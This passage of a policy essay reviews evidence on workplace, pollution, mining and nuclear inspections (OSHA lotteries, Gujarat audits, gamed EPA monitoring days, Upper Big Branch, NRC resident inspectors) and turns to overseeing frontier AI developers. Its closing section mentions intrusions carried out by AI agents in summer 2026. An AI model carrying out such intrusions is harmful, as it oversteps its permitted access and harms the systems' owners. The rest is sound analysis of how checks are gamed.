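The other reason is that an agency learns only about the places it visits. If it follows a model and sends inspectors mostly to foundries, they will find hazards in foundries, and those findings will make the model more likely to recommend foundries next year. A new danger in warehouses might go unnoticed until people get hurt. The agency also needs random visits to measure whether its inspections work. Without OSHA's lottery, nobody could have estimated the 9% effect or built the model of averted injuries. An agency that replaced its lottery with that model would have no good way to tell when the model stopped working.

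Keeping some randomness is cheap. Suppose that an agency makes 1,000 visits a year, that a well-aimed visit prevents 4.8 serious injuries (twice the federal estimate), and that a visit drawn at random from the high-injury list prevents 2.4. If the agency reserves 100 visits for the lottery, it prevents

900 × 4.8 + 100 × 2.4 = 4,560 injuries

instead of 4,800, a loss of 5%. If it drew those 100 from all workplaces and they prevented nothing, the loss would be 10%. That seems a reasonable price for catching some dishonest firms and knowing whether the other 900 visits do any good.

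### More inspections in Gujarat

Random visits work much less well when they are used only to increase the number of inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran a field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. It covered 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Many plants were getting fewer inspections than the regulator's rules required. The researchers chose some plants at random and had the regulator bring them up to the required minimum, which doubled their rate of inspection. The regulator continued to inspect the control plants as before.

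Plants with extra inspections were more than twice as likely as control plants to be cited for violating pollution standards, according to a 2014 version of the paper by Duflo and colleagues. By the measures that an inspectorate usually reports, the experiment was a success. But the plants complied only slightly more often than the control plants, and the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the standard.

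The researchers attribute this to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. It also saved its costly punishments for extreme polluters, so a plant slightly over the limit could receive a citation and carry on much as before. If 5 plants in 100 are extreme polluters, 20 random visits will reach one of them on average. An official with a fair idea of which plants to suspect might reach four or five with the same number.

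Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator and the plants behave, and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment didn't measure this ratio directly, so the estimate depends on the model being roughly right. The 2014 version offers some support, because the average inspection cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as one in the control group.

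The result is a little surprising, since officials who choose whom to inspect can also favour friends or take bribes. In Gujarat, the officials' knowledge seems to have mattered more. Even so, the researchers describe the regulator's information about pollution as poor and estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The results from Gujarat are consistent with the finding that random OSHA inspections reduced injuries in the United States. OSHA chose workplaces at random from a list of unusually dangerous ones, so even its random inspections were well targeted.

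### What inspectors know and how many there are

Better targeting could make up for some of OSHA's lost inspectors, but probably fewer than the simulations suggest. Targeting helps only with planned visits, which are about half of the total. OSHA responds to deaths and serious complaints first, so a shortage of inspectors mostly reduces planned visits.

Suppose that OSHA makes 100 visits, half of them planned, and that each prevents one injury. If it loses 20 visits and they are all planned ones, it prevents 80 injuries. If better targeting also doubles the value of the 30 planned visits that remain, the total is

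50 + 30 × 2 = 110

which is slightly better than before the cuts. But with the same targeting and no cuts, OSHA would have prevented 150. The cuts cost 20 injuries prevented under the old targeting and 40 under the new, so the better an agency gets at choosing where to go, the more it loses by having too few people to send.

How an agency handles its cases matters, as well as where it sends inspectors. The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) reviewed 60 of Cal/OSHA's case files and found that the agency had too few staff and problems with how it handled its work. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't necessarily fix the problems with how it handled its work.

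A regulator of frontier AI developers has very few companies to choose from. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, could visit every frontier developer each year with a fraction of OSHA's staff. Its inspectors would still have to know which models, test results and internal records to ask for.

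## False reports, concealment and auditors paid by the firms they check

Inspectors rely heavily on other people's records, often made by the firm itself or an auditor it pays, and enforcement can change those records without making anyone safer. In Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. A reform that stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors, and added surprise re-checks, cut these false reports by about 80%. In the United States, air was slightly cleaner on days when pollution monitors were running than on days when they were not. The injury reports used in the federal OSHA trial also have weaknesses, but these are probably too small to explain its results.

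### Injuries that never reach the record

An injury reaches OSHA's data only if the worker tells the employer and the employer records and reports it. In their appendix, Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that injuries go unreported at both steps. Younger workers and those in states with less generous compensation are less likely to report their injuries. Small employers are less likely than large ones to tell OSHA about injuries, and employers of all sizes leave out minor injuries more often than serious ones. Employers report amputations quite accurately, but are less reliable on carpal tunnel syndrome and hearing loss, which are harder to diagnose or develop slowly.

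Under-reporting does little harm to a trial if inspections don't affect it, because

recorded injuries = actual injuries × share recorded

Suppose a plant has 20 serious injuries a year and records 70% of them. If an inspection prevents two injuries and the plant still records 70%, both actual and recorded injuries fall by 10%. Researchers using the records would get the percentage right, although they would count only 1.4 prevented injuries instead of 2. They would get the percentage wrong if the inspection also changed the share of injuries the plant records.

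| Invented example | Actual injuries | Share recorded | Recorded injuries | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 20 | 70% | 14 | |
| Safer plant, same records | 18 | 70% | 12.6 | −10% |
| Safer plant, fuller records | 18 | 80% | 14.4 | +3% |
| No safer, more hiding | 20 | 63% | 12.6 | −10% |

A useful inspection can look harmful if it prompts a firm to record more of its injuries. Levine's testimony describes how OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled. These plants are unlikely to have suddenly become twice as dangerous, so at least some of the increase probably came from fuller reporting.

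Hiding injuries is the more worrying error because it can make a useless inspection look effective. Federal inspectors told employers on arrival that their workplace's high injury rate had prompted the visit, so an employer who wanted to avoid another visit could either make the plant safer or record fewer injuries.

Johnson and colleagues checked their result by leaving out every workplace that OSHA had cited for poor injury records, which removed about 7% of the workplaces chosen for inspection and 4% of the others. The estimated fall in serious injuries among the chosen workplaces grew from about 3.5% to 4%. They take this as a sign that the cited workplaces had begun to record more of their injuries, which raised the count and hid some of the benefit. That is plausible, but the change is much smaller than either estimate's margin of error. The check also does little to rule out concealment,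 because OSHA would not have cited an employer who hid injuries successfully.

Other evidence suggests that employers didn't commonly hide injuries. OSHA checked a random sample of employers' survey answers against their injury logs and found few discrepancies, though this check would miss injuries the employer never logged. A Minnesota study avoided this problem by comparing employers' reports for 2003 with workers' compensation claims, and found differences but no systematic under-reporting.

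Compensation claims are harder for an inspection to distort, which is why Levine used them in California. The worker has a strong financial reason to claim, and an OSHA inspection doesn't change anyone's incentive to record the claim. Claims still miss many injuries, but the share they miss should be about the same before and after an inspection. Levine cites research on why most workers with repetitive strain injuries never file a claim. The total cost of claims is probably harder to distort than their number, since an employer can more easily talk a worker out of claiming for a bruise than for a crushed hand.

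Injuries fell by about 9% in both the Californian claims and the federal employers' own reports. If federal employers had hidden many injuries after inspections, their reports should show a noticeably larger fall. The match makes widespread hiding less likely, though it could be a coincidence because the two programmes covered different kinds of firms.

Deaths are even harder to hide, but they are too rare to be very useful in a trial. About 8 million workplaces have 5,070 deaths a year. At that rate, the 13,251 workplaces in the federal trial would have about eight. The true number is probably higher, because these workplaces were large and dangerous, but a 9% fall would still be only one or two deaths a year, too few to distinguish from chance.

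### Cleaner air on monitored days

An accurate reading can also mislead if people know in advance when it will be taken. The EPA lets many sites measure particles in the air on only one day in six, because a site costs about $21,000 a year to run on that schedule and $41,000 to run every day. At the end of each year, the EPA publishes the next year's monitoring dates.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to estimate particle pollution on the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. The satellite estimates particle levels from how much sunlight they block, in squares 10 km across, at about 10:30 each morning. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. The comparison is convincing because almost nothing else follows a six-day cycle. The monitored days fall on different days of the week, and the weather doesn't depend on the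 EPA's schedule.

| Sites | Extra pollution on days when the one-in-six calendar has no monitoring |
|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
| Monitored one day in six, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
| Monitored every day | None detected |
| 490 one-in-six sites, before they closed | 2.1% |
| The same sites, after they closed | None detected |

An average gap of 1.6% is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap was largest where the county was in danger of breaking the limit, which is when an accurate record matters most. Suppose a county records an average of 14.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on monitored days, just under the annual limit of 15 that then applied. If pollution is 7% higher on the other five days, the true average is

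(14.5 + 5 × 15.5) ÷ 6 ≈ 15.3

and the county is over the limit. Few counties would have gained this much in practice, because the large gaps appeared only after bad months and the limit applied to a three-year average.

When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it had monitored and barely changed on the others. People had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days without polluting more later to compensate. The gaming therefore made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, but it did harm by making the other five days look cleaner on record than they were.

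It is less clear who cut pollution on monitored days. The EPA judges whole counties, so a factory gains little by cutting back alone, and factories don't usually see the previous month's readings. Local governments do, and a county that fails the standard faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and use less energy, on a monitored day. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings over ten years, far too few to explain the whole gap. Factories probably did some of the cutting, since large gaps were more common in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often have spare capacity.

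Some local governments may also have switched off air-quality monitors when they were forecasting bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined more than 1,300 American monitors to see whether they shut down at those times. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

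Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the regulator. The rules looked strict because an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some paid as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

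Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years, randomly dividing 473 plants into two groups (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Old system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
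| Re-checks | None until late in the second year | Surprise visits to re-check 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The rules barred the colleges from auditing these plants, so they had no customers to protect.

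Near the end of the trial, the researchers had the colleges re-check some plants under the old system without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks found 19% in that range. Making up a reading was presumably cheaper than taking a real measurement, and one just under the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

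The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points across all pollutants, from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at a plant under the old system. The drop therefore wasn't due to better auditors joining the scheme.

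About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the old one. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could easily be due to chance. The size of the overall fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. If the most extreme readings are capped, the fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

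The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

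The audit reform did little more for compliance than the extra inspections the same regulator was trying at the time. Its benefit came from the dirtiest plants, which those inspections mostly failed to find. Duflo and colleagues estimate that benefit at $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every reformed plant got random assignment, central payment and re-checks from the start, so the trial shows that the package worked but not what each part would achieve alone.

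The accuracy bonus began a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, but when the bonus began, it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the plants under the old system, which suggests that auditors became more honest. The money may not account for the whole increase, because the researchers explained the bonus by showing each auditor how it would have scored in the first year. Learning that their accuracy had been measured may have been enough to make auditors report more honestly.

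There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped. After the colleges re-checked one of an auditor's plants late in the trial, that auditor reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where it had previously had no reason to expect a re-check.

Higher pay alone probably didn't make auditors more honest. An audit firm that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant it was visiting, yet it reported more honestly at the reformed ones. Without re-checks, an auditor could have taken the larger fee and kept inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts of the reform also depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some re-checks.

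### When to trust a report

A firm should not choose its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited firm didn't hire the auditor directly. They point to similar problems in finance, where one study compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the rated companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Assigning auditors at random has a drawback when the work is complicated, because a new auditor has to spend time learning how the firm operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which might also suit audits of AI developers.

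The auditor's fee should also come from someone other than the firm, and it should be high enough to cover the work. The old fee in Gujarat was so low that even an auditor who didn't care about pleasing the plant would have lost money by measuring everything.

Re-checks don't need to be very common. If each reading has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of facing at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). But the re-checkers have to stay independent of the auditors. The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

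Checks should be unpredictable, or so frequent that the firm can't adjust its behaviour around them. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, at sites monitored one day in three, so doubling the frequency may remove most of the gaming. Random dates could do the same without extra measurements, but the EPA chose a fixed calendar because random dates are harder to administer. In Gujarat, only the re-checks were a surprise. Even the reformed audits took place on dates arranged in advance, so a plant could have run its pollution controls properly just for the day.

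India has since adopted part of this. Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports that the new scheme cited the trial's findings. National rules from August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report normally prevails, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The official must give written reasons, but nobody has to publish the audit, so the public may never learn that an official overruled an auditor who found a violation.

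## Inspection where the harm is a rare disaster

No study shows how much inspections reduce the risk of explosions, meltdowns or mine disasters. Researchers could measure OSHA's effect because injuries are common. A typical workplace in the federal lottery had more than 20 serious injuries in five years, so a 9% fall was detectable across thousands of workplaces. Disasters are far too rare to measure this way, and they often have different causes from ordinary injuries. The case for inspecting refineries, mines and reactors therefore rests mostly on accident inquiries and engineering judgement.

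### How little a clean record proves

Suppose every firm in an industry has the same yearly probability p of a disaster. The chance of seeing no disaster in n firm-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

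If five AI developers go four years without a disaster, they have 20 firm-years of clean record, and the upper bound on each firm's annual risk is 3/20, or 15% (13.9% if calculated exactly). At that rate, at least one of the five would have a disaster in more than half of all years. The true risk may be much lower, but four years is too short a record to establish that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 from the record alone would take the same five firms 600 years without a disaster, with their risk constant throughout.

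Measuring the effect of inspections is harder still, because it means comparing two small rates. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 50 disasters in the control group and 25 in the inspected group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the disaster rate. American coal mines had five disasters (accidents with at least five deaths) between 2000 and 2014. At that rate, with half the mines as controls, the trial would take about 300 years. Detecting a 9% fall would take about 3,500 disasters.

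Inspections that cut injuries by 9% may cut disasters by much more, or not at all. A disaster often requires several safeguards to fail together. Suppose a tank overflows only if a gauge, an alarm and an operator all fail, each independently with a probability of 10%. The chance of an overflow is then 1 in 1,000. If an inspection makes each failure 9% less likely, that chance falls by 25% (1 − 0.91³ ≈ 0.25). If the inspector checks only ladders and gloves, it doesn't fall. And if one budget cut can disable all three safeguards at once, the failures aren't independent and 1 in 1,000 is much too low. We can't tell from the injury studies which of these cases applies.

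### Texas City and leading indicators

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and its vapour exploded near trailers where contractors were working. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* that the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

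At the CSB's urging, BP set up and paid for an 11-member panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) focused on process safety, which means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can occur when a plant loses control of dangerous materials. Personal safety covers the falls, cuts and strained backs that make up most injury statistics. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* reports the panel's finding that BP had significantly improved its personal injury rates before the explosion and had mistaken this for evidence that its process safety was acceptable.

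A company could easily mistake fewer injuries for a lower risk of disaster. A refinery might have 10 injuries a year and a 1% yearly chance of an explosion. Suppose its managers halve the injuries with a campaign about handrails and gloves, but double the chance of an explosion by postponing maintenance. In 98 years out of 100 there will be no explosion, and the injury record will show only the improvement.

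Safety engineers try to deal with this by using leading indicators, which measure the condition of safeguards before an accident happens. Lagging indicators count the harm afterwards. Some examples:

| Site | Lagging indicators | Leading indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery | Deaths, days off work | Overdue tests of relief valves, alarms that fail a test |
| Coal mine | Deaths, roof-fall injuries | High methane readings, coal dust left on the floor |
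| Nuclear reactor | Radiation releases | Backup pumps that fail a test, staff scores in emergency drills |

The Baker panel recommended that BP use both leading and lagging indicators for process safety, and the CSB also called for new indicators. Leading indicators have the advantage of changing often enough to study. An inspectorate could choose which refineries to inspect by lottery and find out within a year or two whether inspections reduce the number of overdue valve tests. The trial wouldn't show whether overdue tests lead to explosions, so that link would still rest on engineering reasoning. This is usually reasonable, since a relief valve stuck shut can't relieve pressure. Such reasoning is less convincing for something like a survey of safety culture. Leading indicators can also be gamed, as described earlier, because a manager who has to report fewer overdue tests can reschedule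 them.

The panel's findings are good evidence that a company's injury rate can improve while it has a serious risk of disaster, since one example is enough to show this is possible. They are weaker evidence about what causes disasters. The panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, but only Texas City had an explosion like this one. Nobody examined a comparable set of refineries that had escaped disaster, so the same deficiencies may have been common there too.

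### Mines that inspectors visit several times a year

Mining is a test case for what happens when inspection is almost certain. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must fully inspect every underground mine four times a year and every surface mine twice. By contrast, OSHA inspects the average American workplace about once a century. MSHA (2018) reports that it completed every required coal-mine inspection from 2011 to 2017, and that its inspectors spent about 250 hours a year at the average mine.

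MSHA used to miss some of these visits. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, studied what happened after the agency announced in October 2007 that it would complete all of them. They estimate that accidents fell by about 40% at surface mines and 20% at underground mines where the local office increased its inspections by more than the median office did. Inspections at those mines had risen by only about 40% at surface mines and 10% at underground mines.

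These estimates look too large. They depend on assuming that accidents at these mines would otherwise have continued on their earlier trend. In the simple averages, accidents fell by 9% from the last nine months of 2007 to 2008–09 at underground mines whose office had stepped up its inspections, but by 12% at the other underground mines. Gmeiner and Gmeiner argue that accidents at the second group were already falling. That is possible, but the result then depends heavily on how they drew the trend lines. They also cite Kniesner and Leeth, who tried over 200 statistical models of underground coal mines in 2004 and concluded that regulation had essentially no effect.

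The same study found no response to higher fines. MSHA raised its penalties in April 2007, increasing the average fine in one official example, a Peabody coal mine, from $68 to $586. Accidents didn't change noticeably between that increase and the start of the extra inspections. Very large fines may have more effect. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) reports that after a coal mine received a "flagrant" violation, which can cost up to $220,000, its injuries fell by 20% and its productivity by 6%. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Mines that receive these citations have usually had a recent bad spell, so regression to the mean may explain part of the fall in injuries.

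All of these results concern ordinary accidents. In Gmeiner and Gmeiner's data, 27% of injuries led to no time off and no restriction on the miner's work.

### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia owned by Massey Energy. It was the worst American coal-mining disaster in 40 years, and it happened despite frequent inspections. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had issued more than 500 citations and orders at the mine in 2009, more than one a day.

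Massey contested most of the resulting fines. Under mining law, unlike OSHA's rules, an employer generally has to fix the hazard even while contesting the citation. Gmeiner and Gmeiner report that over half of mine citations between 2004 and 2009 set a deadline of a day or less for the fix, and an inspector can order miners out of the affected area if the operator misses it. But the contests delayed tougher treatment for repeat offenders. MSHA could declare that a mine had a "pattern of violations", after which each further serious violation would lead to an order withdrawing miners from the area. At the time, it counted only final citations, and a contested citation didn't become final until the case ended. With thousands of cases waiting for a hearing, an operator could postpone the declaration for years by contesting everything. MSHA dropped the requirement for final citations in 2013.

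MSHA's own work was also poor in places. At a U.S. Senate hearing about a year after the disaster, a senator described an MSHA report on supervisors who had inadequately reviewed inspectors' citations and their judgements of how serious the violations were. Those judgements determine the fine and whether a violation counts towards a pattern of violations.

Investigators found that Massey's staff also warned miners underground when an inspector arrived, and that its managers recorded some hazards in a set of books that inspectors didn't see. Even so, the company had claimed an exemplary safety record, according to a trade union blog post quoted in ISHN's *Wall Street reforms will open mining companies' safety records*.

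The Upper Big Branch mine exploded despite frequent inspections and hundreds of citations, so these don't guarantee safety. They may still have prevented explosions at other mines, though nobody knows how many. Quicker escalation would plausibly have saved the 29 miners, since an order to leave the mine would have removed them from danger, but this claim rests on reconstructing a single accident.

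### Telling investors about citations

Three months after the disaster, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law with a section on mine safety. It requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly companies listed on the stock market, to include their safety citations in their financial reports. They must also file a separate notice, an 8-K, whenever MSHA issues an "imminent danger" order. MSHA already published all of this on its website, so the law only made the information more visible. Like OSHA's press releases, the law is therefore a good test of the effect of publicity.

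Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners didn't. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* gives the main results:

| Outcome at mines with SEC-registered owners, relative to others | Change |
|---|---|
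| Safety citations | −11% |
| Injuries | −13% |
| Productivity | −0.9% |

Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the study covered 151 registered owners and that the 11% fall was in citations per hour of inspection, so a change in the amount of inspection can't explain it. A listed company with a new reason to look safe might also record fewer injuries, but it would find it harder to lower its citations this way, because inspectors write them.

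Investors seemed to notice the filings. The median share price fell 1.4 percentage points more when a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on MSHA's website, and mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much after an imminent danger order.

The main doubt is about timing, because some of the 13% might be a response to the Upper Big Branch disaster instead of the disclosure law. Massey was a listed company, so the disaster may have frightened the managers and shareholders of other listed companies more than it frightened private owners. This is still fairly good causal evidence that publicity can reduce violations and ordinary injuries even when the information is already public. It can't show whether disclosure prevents explosions, for the same reason that the inspection studies can't.

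### Inspectors who work at the plant

The American nuclear power industry has the most intensive inspection of any industry discussed here. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant and has about 150 in total, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Before the resident programme, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent about 25% of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). A pilot of the programme began in 1974, and the permanent version began in 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 sped up its expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

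On a typical day, a resident might visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch a test of a backup pump, and check that the plant has fixed problems it found earlier. Residents also listen to employees' safety concerns, sometimes work at night or on weekends, and make the NRC's first assessment when something goes wrong. They see leading indicators directly, while an OSHA inspector on a single visit mostly sees a plant's condition that day.

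Resident inspectors are at risk of capture, meaning that they come to see things as the company does, because they usually live near the plant and spend every working day with its staff. The NRC therefore limits them to seven years at one plant, discourages them from attending social events with plant employees, and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors.

A drawback of rotation is that a newly arrived inspector doesn't know the plant. In practice, many residents leave long before seven years. In November 1997, residents had spent an average of 1.4 years at their current site and senior residents 2.1 years, according to NRC (1997). With so little time at each site, inexperience was probably a bigger problem than capture.

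There are many accounts of resident inspectors catching dangerous faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, credits them with catching safety problems at the Oconee, Browns Ferry and Kewaunee plants. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant problems. These cases show that inspectors find faults, but we can't tell from them how many of those faults the plants would soon have found themselves, or how many would have led to an accident.

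### What the nuclear studies measure

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from over 1,000 NRC inspections to study violations that inspectors had missed. Violation counts, like injury counts, depend on how much gets recorded. A plant with 10 recorded violations might have 12 in total if its inspector was thorough, or 40 if the inspector was careless. Feinstein used a statistical model to separate these cases by estimating how much detection varied between inspectors. The study also examined whether undetected violations were related to "abnormal occurrences", the NRC's term for significant safety events. It helps show how reliable inspection records are, but it doesn't compare plants with and without inspectors.

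When American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities whose prices were regulated sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others. The sold reactors generated more electricity and also became safer, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. A likely reason for the improvement is that a company selling power at market prices loses revenue whenever a fault shuts its reactor down. The study is useful evidence about incentives, but it can't measure the effect of resident inspectors, because every reactor had them both before and after its sale.

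The closest attempt compares experienced resident inspectors with inexperienced ones. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2024), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that plants farther from the NRC's regional office had more safety incidents and staff less well trained for emergencies. The NRC also tended to send less experienced inspectors to these plants. In a later version of the paper, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) estimate that doubling an inspector's experience raises staff scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. They value this at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses for the industry, which seems a lot for such a small change in a test score. Remote plants may also struggle to recruit good staff, which would lower scores regardless of the inspector. Even if the estimate is right, it measures the value of having a more experienced inspector, not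 the value of having an inspector at all.

In *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, Bizet, Bonev and Leveque studied French local commissions that monitor nuclear plants and keep nearby residents informed. They found that the commissions' monitoring made plants significantly more likely to comply with the rules on reporting their own incidents, but had little or no direct effect on safety. The commissions have a different job from inspectors, so the result is weak evidence about the NRC's resident inspectors. But as with OSHA's record-keeping fines, closer monitoring seems to have changed what plants reported more than how safe they were.

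None of these studies identifies the effect of resident inspectors on safety, let alone on meltdowns. Every American plant has had resident inspectors since 1981, so there has been no comparison group since then.

### Fewer inspection hours at American reactors

In March 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. It kept the two resident inspectors at each plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) presents the cut as a response to 25 years of safe operation.

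That record alone doesn't rule out a meltdown somewhere in the fleet every eight or nine years. About 100 reactors ran for 25 years without a meltdown, which is 2,500 reactor-years, so the upper bound on the meltdown rate is 3/2,500, or 0.12% a year for each reactor.

The NRC's staff had better evidence, most of it from leading indicators. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that "accident sequence precursors" (faults or events that could have led towards a serious accident) fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Emergency shutdowns have roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. Serious inspection findings have been about 70% less common since 2015 than before. A typical two-reactor site still got 2,012 hours of inspection a year, 7% less than in 2000.

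These figures are good evidence that reactors have become safer, but they don't show that reactors need less inspection. If inspectors helped make reactors safer, cutting their hours could reverse some of the improvement. The staff attribute the improvement to plant modifications and better maintenance, among other things, and acknowledge that they can't calculate exactly how many inspection hours reactors need. In September 2026, leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its many reforms on safety.

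The NRC could have used the cuts to gather the missing evidence by reducing hours at half of its sites, chosen by lottery, and waiting a few years before cutting the rest. It could then have compared emergency shutdowns and precursors in the two groups, although with so few plants, the comparison would have revealed only a fairly large effect. Cutting hours everywhere allows only a before-and-after comparison. Inspection findings will be a poor measure of safety, since inspectors with less time will probably find less and the NRC has decided to document fewer minor findings.

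### Which claims have causal evidence

| Claim | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Inspections reduce ordinary injuries at dangerous workplaces | Causal: lotteries and cutoffs |
| Disclosure to investors reduces mine citations and injuries | Causal, with some doubt about the timing |
| More frequent inspections reduce ordinary mine accidents | Causal studies that disagree |
| More experienced resident inspectors improve emergency training | One observational study, small effect |
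| An improving injury rate can hide a high risk of disaster | Accident inquiry (Texas City) |
| Faster escalation would have prevented Upper Big Branch | Accident inquiry |
| Resident inspectors make meltdowns less likely | Engineering judgement and individual cases |

Lack of causal evidence is a poor reason to reject the last claim. An inspector who finds a broken backup pump and gets it repaired has almost certainly made a meltdown less likely. We can be confident of this because engineers have studied reactor failures for decades and know what happens without the pump. Nobody understands AI failures as well, so the same kind of judgement deserves less confidence when considering proposals to put resident inspectors at AI developers.

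## Enforcement powers over frontier AI developers and their first uses

The European Commission can demand documents from an AI developer, test its models and fine it up to 3% of its turnover. California makes developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and its attorney general can sue those that don't. Neither the European Union nor California keeps resident inspectors at developers. Both governments are investigating intrusions that AI agents carried out in the summer of 2026, and California has sued OpenAI. But by early December neither had established that a developer broke a safety rule.

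### What the European Union requires

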